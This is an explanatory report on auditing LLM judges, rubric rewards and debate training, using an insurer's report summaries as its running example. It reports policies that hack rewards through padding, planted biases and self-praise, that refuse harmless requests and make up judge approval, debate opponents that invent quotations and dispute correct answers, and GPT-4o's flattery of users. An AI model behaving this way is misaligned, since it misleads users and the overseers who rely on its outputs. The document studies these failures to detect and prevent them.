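The researchers sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response had only implied or left out. In 29%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The proportions were similar for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. The insurer could try splitting in two a criterion such as "states the roof's condition and the surveyor's doubts about it", so that a response that meets only one part can't earn full credit.

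The panel can be wrong, so some of the strong judge's supposed errors may be the panel's. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared each judge with medical and science experts, the panel members and gpt-oss-120b all scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75.

The evidence for gaps in the rubric comes from the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that reward including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%.

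This imbalance can encourage padding. Suppose the insurer's rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including particular facts and one for containing no false statements. A summary loses a tenth of the available reward for its first false statement and nothing for any others, because it has already failed that criterion. After one error, adding more claims can raise its reward but can't lower it.

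The instructions for the comparison without a rubric weaken the 78.4% result somewhat, because they required the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. Some decline was therefore likely once the responses became longer and contained more errors. The study also had only one run per setting and no human ratings of overall quality.

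### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which biases the judge has or when the policy starts exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, in which both are known. One judge scores each response against the rubric. A second checks for a chosen feature, which adds 0.5 to the reward if present. The researchers can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

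They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on instruction-following and medical questions with four planted biases, one at a time: particular words, blessing phrases or a reassuring tone, a rigid three-part format, and self-praise. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The table gives the step at which the bonus and the feature both became common, and the odds ratio between the feature and a good rubric score during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means better responses had the feature more often.

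| Questions | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each set of questions, features that tended to appear in good responses spread sooner, much as the word "AI" spread alongside better answers in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect the policy produced the feature too rarely to learn from the bonus.

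A test run of 200 steps would have missed three of the six cases. Su's model changed after about 400 steps, and in the policies that learned to refuse, refusals rose sharply between steps 700 and 1,000. Steps aren't directly comparable across pipelines, but the insurer can't rely on a brief trial and should keep checking during the full run.

A benchmark graded by another language model could also fail to show the damage. A model trained with a planted bias toward self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the self-praising model scored slightly higher.

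Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs without access to the planted bonus. It compares early and late outputs, proposes a possible shortcut and measures how its frequency changes. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when exploitation began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison does not measure the false-alarm rate.

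People can recognize these shortcuts consistently once they know what to look for. Five of the paper's authors labeled 120 outputs without knowing which stage of training each came from, and all five gave the same label to 85. They had a description of each shortcut, so the exercise doesn't show whether they could have discovered the shortcuts themselves.

### How much better judges and rubrics help

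A natural defense of language-model judges is that these failures come from weak judges and careless rubrics, and there is good evidence for it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge made far fewer errors and reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half.

Changing how the rubric is used can also help. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides about 30% or 50% of the criteria during training, and hides the same ones for every response to a prompt so that GRPO compares the responses fairly. This reduced reward hacking on two pairs of benchmarks, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and no measurable loss on the training tasks. It also kept responses more varied late in training. But hiding criteria can't add a missing one, so an insurer whose rubric doesn't cover padding would still have to add that criterion.

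The refusals are the strongest evidence against relying on this defense alone. Reasoning improved the fitted judges, as measured by the gold judge's scores, but the policies trained on them learned to refuse harmless requests. A better judge has fewer flaws to exploit, but an auditor who checks the policy with a similar judge is less likely to notice those that remain. Newer judges are stronger than the ones in these experiments and may well reject these particular tricks. The insurer would need to test that by training a policy against the newer judge.

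### How fitted judges age

A judge trained on responses from one generation of models may do worse on responses from the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, fine-tuned three models to tell the correct response from the incorrect one in a pair. They trained the judges on pairs written by older, weaker models and tested them on pairs from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of model and training method.

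Part of that fall could be because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. A fairer comparison uses the same newer responses to test judges trained on old data and judges trained on new data. Training on the newer responses improved accuracy in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The newly trained judges were nearly as good as the old ones on older responses, so replacing an outdated judge loses little accuracy on them. Training the old judge further on new responses achieved much of the same gain, and nearly all of it for two of the three models.

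Unfamiliar questions were often a bigger problem. In all but one case, judges were less accurate on questions they hadn't been trained on, by as much as 10.2 points. The insurer should therefore retest a fitted judge when it changes its base model or starts covering a new kind of building. A judge can also become outdated during a single training run, as the model it grades changes.

### Checks on a judge

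*Hidden ground truth.* The insurer can keep some reports out of training, along with a surveyor's complete list of the important defects and doubts for each one. At each checkpoint, the policy summarizes these reports, the judge scores the summaries, and a surveyor marks them against the lists. The main warning sign is a rise in the share of bad summaries that the judge accepts. By the sample-size formula used for phrase counts, detecting a rise from 65% to 90%, about as large as Zhou's, takes only 40 bad summaries from each checkpoint, which must be written by the policy itself rather than taken from a fixed set.

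The auditor should score the same outputs with judges from at least two other developers and track how far their scores differ from the training judge's. Growing disagreement is a reason to read the outputs, but agreement doesn't show that the policy is sound, since Zhou's judges from three model families unanimously accepted over half of the wrong answers. The other judges will be more useful if they work differently from the training judge. One could list the report's defects before reading the summary, and another could compare summaries without the rubric. The insurer could also add an opponent that argues against each summary.

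Before training, the auditor can use paired edits to test whether headers, extra length or a closing line of self-praise raises the judge's score. To test the monitoring, the engineers can secretly add a bonus for a harmless feature in a run they intend to discard, then give the auditor only the outputs and total scores. They should choose a feature the starting model already produces occasionally, and include some runs without the bonus to measure false alarms. An auditor who can't find the habits that the bonus trained shouldn't put much trust in a clean result from the real run.

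At every checkpoint, someone should read the 20 outputs that the judge scored highest, alongside the original requests. If 10% of the top-scored outputs share an obvious flaw, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one output with that flaw. The reader should form an opinion of each output before looking at the judge's explanation, which described the refusal as correct in the essay case.

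## Checking a debate that supplies the training reward

Without a debate, the insurer's judge has to search a two-hundred-page report by itself for any warning the summary left out. In a debate, an opponent reads the same report and earns reward by persuading the judge that the summary is bad. If the opponent quotes the surveyor's doubts about the roof from page 140, the judge only has to check that page. An auditor can read the whole exchange, but not the judge's real reasons for its verdict. The opponent also changes during training, so testing the judge alone no longer covers the whole evaluator.

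### The assumption that lies are easier to expose than to tell

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two players each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which player gave the most true and useful information, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

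The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the first player says there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. It must also say how many of them are below 500,000. Since the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After 20 halvings, the players disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

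Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent has to know which half contains the mistake.

Another experiment tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels, which the two players took turns choosing. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with the players' choices. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% when the player arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to name a digit in advance.

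This test favored honesty more than a text debate would, because neither player could fake a pixel, whereas a player in a text debate can invent a quotation. Before the judge reads any quotation, the insurer should therefore have a script check it against the report.

### Training both sides of a debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had already trained models to debate, but they assigned each player one of two answers to defend. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the policy write its own answer. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) Each debate in their main experiment had four steps:

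1. The policy, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem.
2. The same policy, given a different prompt, played the opponent and wrote a critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the problem, the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
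4. The first player's reward, $r$, was the share of votes in its favour, and the opponent's was $1-r$. Six votes out of eight gave them 0.75 and 0.25.

Each role trained on roughly half of each batch, while the judge stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and quickly passed it. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained the policy with the judge but no opponent, and with a reward for matching the correct answer.

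They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. $p$ is the share of all answers that are right, and $q$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0.

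Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A lenient judge accepts all 75, along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. A stricter judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Both judges are 80% accurate, but the lenient one has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.40 and the stricter one 0.54. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because, when most answers are right, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything.

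The main results were as follows:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 | Fell |
| Debate | 0.747 | Stayed roughly level |
| Correct answers | 0.773 | Stayed roughly level |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers:

$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45$$

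The 45% is a ratio of two small differences, so it is imprecise. The published intervals imply a gain from debate of about 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points. Even with the 4.7-point gap held fixed, the recovered share could be anywhere from about 15% to 75%. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent and so overstate certainty. They pooled three runs for the judge alone and four for debate, but had only one run with correct answers.

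The stability after the peak matters more than the extra two points. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy and MCC fell. A developer without correct answers would have had no way to tell when to stop, and the checkpoint with the highest reward would have been a poor choice. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so stopping late did little harm.

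An example from late in the judge-only training shows what an opponent can add. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in numerical order, and a secretary types letters from the top. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible afterwards. The policy assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first, so it answered $2^7 = 128$. It also made up approval from the judge, and the real judge accepted the answer. The correct count is 704. An opponent could point out in one sentence that the secretary may also type letter 9 before lunch, or between or after the other remaining letters.

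Slower training may explain some of the stability, though. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show whether a lower learning rate would have delayed the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, true quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a policy that moves more slowly should decline later.

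A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its MCC was best preserved when the first player could answer the opponent's critique, less well when the opponent critiqued without a reply, and worst without an opponent. Both kinds of debate presumably used the lower learning rate, so the benefit of the extra turn is harder to attribute to slow training. The extra turn did not help with the standard judge.

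### A dishonest opponent

Without a word limit, the opponent wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the policy's accuracy collapsed. Word limits prevented this, but the critiques still contained bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The opponent also complained that wording was ambiguous, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With a weakened judge, the opponent routinely made up quotations from the solution.

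The default prompt told the opponent to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The opponent often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, since persuading the judge that a solution is right earns it nothing. An auditor therefore can't tell from the prompt how a trained opponent will behave. Irving and colleagues had tried to avoid this incentive to dispute correct answers by letting both players choose what to argue for, including the same answer. In Kenton and colleagues' version, an opponent facing a correct solution can win votes only if the judge makes a mistake.

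Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the opponent may lie, because the developer deploys only the policy's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the opponent to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt. Whether this works depends on which answers the lies hurt, because the policy learns from the difference in reward between answers to the same problem. Here are some made-up acceptance rates:

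| Opponent and judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Opponent lies, judge checks its claims | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Opponent lies, judge believes almost everything | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

In the second row, the opponent reduces the reward for many right answers, but the policy has a stronger incentive to be right than it had without an opponent. In the third row, that incentive is almost gone, which could explain why accuracy collapsed without word limits.

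Some evidence supports the second case. Kenton and colleagues prompted an opponent to mislead the weakened judge, and the opponent invented arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge performed worse, but the policy's accuracy improved by about as much as it did with an ordinary opponent.

But all of these problems had a single correct answer. The insurer's summaries can be accurate in several ways, and a dishonest opponent may attack some of them more successfully than others. For example, it might win 30% of the votes by accusing every cautious summary of refusing to commit, but only 10% with its best attack on an equally accurate, blunter summary. The blunt summary would then get 0.2 more reward. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum against this opponent would multiply the odds of the blunt version over the cautious one by $e^2$, or about 7. Even if the insurer discarded every critique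 and shipped only the summarizer, the summarizer could still have learned to leave out doubt.

The same weights played both the summarizer and its opponent, so the released model has also practised overstating criticism, even though the critiques are discarded. Kenton and colleagues note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and they leave debate's effects on traits such as sycophancy and deception to future work. The auditor should ask the finished summarizer to review someone else's summary and check whether it invents faults. Training separate weights for the opponent would avoid the problem but double the memory needed.

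### Whether the opponent needs training

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained both roles on mathematics problems. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both sides, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged. The policy's accuracy rose, and both versions of the debate did better than the judge alone but worse than training on correct answers. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the four-turn version, the opponent learned to agree with a solution at first, then attack it in the final turn, when the first player could no longer reply.

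In both studies, the opponent learned to exploit the judge while the policy became more accurate. Only Kenton and colleagues' standard judge held up, and their word limits may be one reason. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, or more than 500 words. Their judge was also weaker, and the decline was slower with Qwen3 as the judge. They report a single random seed and say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only prompts. Their accuracy gains are therefore weaker evidence than the critiques, which anyone can read in the transcripts.

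If a trained opponent learns to cheat, the insurer might prefer one that only follows a prompt. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested such an opponent without training any model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and, as the opponent, 50 critiques of each one. A weaker model judged every pair. The researchers could then calculate which solution would win if they selected only the solver's best attempts, or the opponent's as well.

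On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding an opponent to critique the solutions reversed the decline. Selecting the opponent's best critiques made no detectable difference. However, the main experiments covered only 28 problems and the estimates became noisier as selection became stronger, so this doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Adding a reply to the critique helped on programming and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

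Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Their preliminary runs with frozen opponents did no better than the judge alone, and they consider it essential to train the two sides together. The results may be compatible, because a frozen opponent and a frozen judge form a fixed evaluator. Choosing among 10 or 20 solutions may not be enough to find its weaknesses, while thousands of training updates might be. The insurer can still use Arcadia Alignment's method as a first test, since eight summaries of a report with eight critiques of each take only 72 calls to the policy and 64 verdicts.

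Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested which judges benefit from an untrained opponent, using five pairs of a stronger debating model and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. Compared with hearing only the first player's defence, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no significant effect in the other two.

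In the three successful pairs, the opponent was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the opponent's claims. In the other two, the opponent was no better, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without an opponent to 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before training.

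Passing that test doesn't guarantee the benefit will last. Elasky and colleagues' opponent could agree with an answer, and in the successful pairs the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the opponent's. An opponent trained on a reward of $1-r$ soon objects to almost everything, so the judge can no longer learn anything from the objection alone. The judge then has to rely on the details of the critique, and the auditor needs to repeat the test with the trained opponent.

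### Flaws that neither player can find

Even an honest and capable opponent may know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found this problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest player could build a long argument in which almost every step was true. The honest player knew the conclusion was false but could only say that some step was probably wrong.

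They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, though nobody has published them. The dishonest player claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. A standard test shows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, the honest player would have to learn something about the factors, and repeating the split with different values of $X$ would eventually reveal a factor.

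An honest argument can look much like a flawed one to the judge. Suppose one player says that all thousand steps of an argument are sound, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. If there is exactly one mistake, checking 50 steps at random finds it only 5% of the time. So exposing a lie can be much harder than telling one, contrary to the claim on which Irving and colleagues based debate. Kenton and colleagues' experiments barely tested this, because an opponent can check a whole competition solution. A conclusion drawn from two hundred pages of inspection notes would be harder to check.

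*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The first player, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. The prover earns reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction.

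Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither player knows which. In the older kind of debate, an opponent guessing at random would challenge a true claim nine times out of ten. Here, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats this strategy one level down, the error is about 0.01, so it gains little from hiding a flaw that neither player can find.

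The drawback is that the protocol errs towards rejecting unstable arguments, even true ones, because the estimator can defeat them by doubting many of their steps slightly. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For a claim that a building is safe because all 20 of its beams are sound, ρ is 20, so a 1% doubt about each beam could add up to a 20% doubt about the building. If two-thirds of studies favour a drug, ρ is only 4 for the claim that most do.

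Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can receive an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. The average reward of a prover that is often wrong can be held close to that amount multiplied by its accuracy. In theory, a developer could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked, but the margin may be tiny. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover's minimum average is 1/256, or about 0.004, while the reward from the final round alone can reach 1. If the prover could predict the direction of the error in the estimator's last probabilities, an average error of 0.004 would give it as much reward as being right. The proof also limits how much more computing power the estimator needs than the prover, but halving the allowed error quadruples that limit.

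These guarantees assume that the final human judgment is reliable and that training reaches the intended equilibrium. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in how the original theorem defined stability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows, in a different formal model, that even a little noise in the verifier's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately, and that opposing players can be worse for learning than cooperating ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* adds that training needs guarantees about exploration, because no verdict can reward a good answer that the policy never tries.

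Prover-verifier games make the answer itself easier to check, rather than adding a debate about it. According to Elasky and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained provers to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. The insurer could similarly train its summarizer to cite a page for every claim. But the method optimizes for reasoning that is easy to follow, not for true conclusions, and a summary can cite twenty pages correctly and still omit page 140.

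### Checks on a debate

Before training, the auditor should give the judge correct summaries with false critiques and count how often the judge changes its verdict. Repeating the test without bold type or capitals shows how much of the effect comes from emphasis. The auditor should also plant errors in some summaries and check whether the opponent objects. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate provides an accurate signal only if both players try to win, and two copies of one model could cooperate instead.

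During training, the auditor needs a surveyor's verdict on a fresh sample of the policy's summaries at every checkpoint. The auditor should record the share of good summaries the judge rejects separately from the share of bad ones it accepts, because an opponent that exploits the judge mainly raises the first. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in the share of good summaries rejected takes about 60 good summaries per checkpoint. MCC is a useful overall measure, but it can fall because the policy has improved. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of good summaries and 40% of bad ones has an MCC of 0.53 when 65% of the summaries are good and 0.42 when 90% are.

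An audit also needs to split the opponent's win rate by whether the summary was good. If the opponent wins nearly every debate in both groups, the players can learn little more from the reward. A steady win rate can mean that both players have stopped learning or that they are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues paired each checkpoint with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Their first player seemed to improve for roughly the first 40% of training, and the opponent for the first 25%.

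Someone should also read debates in which the verdict was wrong. If one tactic appears in 10% of them, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. The reader should check whether the opponent reversed its position between its first and last turns, and whether the judge verified the decisive claim or only repeated it. The reader should examine wrongly rejected summaries as closely as wrongly accepted ones. If most of the good summaries that lose contain phrases such as "could not confirm", the opponent is probably training the summarizer to drop them.

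## Tracing a model's habit back to the reward that taught it

Auditors can't always test the evaluators before training. Often someone notices an odd habit in a model already in use, and the auditor has to work backwards from the habit to the reward. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations, the first into flattery and the second into mentions of goblins.

### The update that flattered its users

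On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

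The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Small changes can add up this way because their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake in 10% of responses, the main reward takes 0.2 points off those responses, and β is 0.1. Three changes to the training each add 0.1 points for agreement:

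| Changes included | Net bonus for agreement | Responses that agree at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 1.5% |
| One | −0.1 | 3.9% |
| Two | 0 | 10% |
| All three | +0.1 | 23% |

An auditor would need about 690 conversations per model to detect the effect of one change, but only about 32 to detect the effect of all three. Testing the changes separately therefore doesn't replace testing the combined model.

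OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized the company for not running the right tests. The check most likely to have caught the problem is a sycophancy test, which could have given the old and new models the same bad ideas and counted how often each endorsed them. In an informal version of this test after the launch, one user proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

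The A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version, could not have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI compared versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return daily. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

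Some expert testers sensed a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. OpenAI launched it anyway because the A/B results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

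Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding it had made by late March, so it rolled back to a version from then that was also sycophantic. A test that compared the April update only with that version would have used an already sycophantic model as its baseline. The auditor also needs an older baseline or a fixed limit on acceptable sycophancy.

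The evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence about the launch decision. OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company was more guarded in its published account, saying that each change may have contributed. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so the story of the launch doesn't rest on OpenAI's statements alone, but nobody outside the company has checked whether the reward was the cause.

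### Where the goblins came from

The second investigation got closer to a specific reward. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, but OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming. It hasn't published the underlying rates, so the 175% rise could be from 1 use per 100,000 responses to 2.75.

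With GPT-5.4, the words became even more common. This time OpenAI found that they clustered among users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. The instructions explained some of this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training.

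OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not of pairs of outputs, and it doesn't measure how large the bonus was. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would be positive about 1% of the time. The chance of seeing such a result by luck is somewhat higher because OpenAI looked at more than one signal, but OpenAI had already found most of the mentions under the same personality.

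The comparison also can't distinguish a reward for goblins from a reward for playfulness. A playful output is more likely to mention a goblin and more likely to score well on playfulness, even if the word itself earns nothing. Under Shapira and colleagues' condition, the word could spread in either case. The difference matters for fixing the habit, because a signal that rewards whimsical metaphors in general will encourage mentions of other creatures even after the model stops mentioning goblins. OpenAI later searched its training data and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

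#### The spread to other responses

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change in responses to other prompts. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one can change its responses to others. OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, both with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions tripled from 1% to 3% of responses, the rate without them might triple from 0.01% to 0.03%.

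The habit could also spread through reused outputs, because developers often fine-tune a model on responses that an earlier model wrote. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. If the developer then trains the new model on the same reward, the bonus for a word multiplies that word's odds a second time, as it does when training restarts with a new reference model.

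OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this came from the inherited data and how much from rewards in GPT-5.5's own training.

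GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this doesn't show that the habit had left the model's weights. Nerdy responses had contained two-thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions, and users could no longer request those responses. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless clearly relevant. An auditor who tested only Codex could have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the habit, when the instruction was suppressing it.

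Outsiders could confirm the habit but not its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* (2026) quotes a statement from Arena, the chatbot-comparison site, that its own traffic showed the rise in goblin mentions and that it had not told the models to avoid creatures. The author spent about an hour trying to elicit goblins with simple prompts. GPT-5.5 mentioned none in ten answers about fantasy and adventure, and the author doubted that training was the cause. OpenAI's account, published the same week, contradicts this. Ten answers without a goblin rule out only rates above about 26%, and questions about fantasy don't call for metaphors.

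### A procedure for tracing a habit

An auditor with access to the training records can use OpenAI's approach on other habits, with two additions:

1. Define the habit precisely enough to count it, then measure its rate in every saved version of the model. The version where the rate jumps narrows down which training changes to examine.
2. Split the outputs by anything that varied in training or use, such as standing instructions, language or type of task, and look for clusters.
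3. Collect outputs that the evaluators scored during training. For each reward signal separately, compare outputs for the same prompt with and without the habit.
4. Edit the habit into and out of otherwise identical outputs, and rescore them with the suspected signal.
5. Retrain from the same checkpoint without that signal. Measure the habit in all the conditions from step 2, including those where the signal never applied.
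6. Search for the habit in every dataset that contains the model's outputs, and list the later models that trained on them.

OpenAI's account does not describe the paired edits or the retraining run, which are added here, so its evidence comes mainly from the clustering and the same-task comparison.

For that comparison, let $P$ be the set of prompts that have outputs of both kinds, and let $\bar r_k$ be the average score from signal $k$. The average gap is

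$$\Delta_k=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\big[\bar r_k(x,\text{with})-\bar r_k(x,\text{without})\big]$$

Suppose the insurer had used three signals and wanted to know which one spread "on balance":

| Signal | Weight | Average gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.0 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Clarity judge | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Professional-tone score | 0.1 | +3.00 | +0.30 |

The tone score has the smallest weight but accounts for the whole 0.30 bonus. If the insurer saved only the total reward, the auditor has to rescore the outputs with the archived evaluators to fill in this table.

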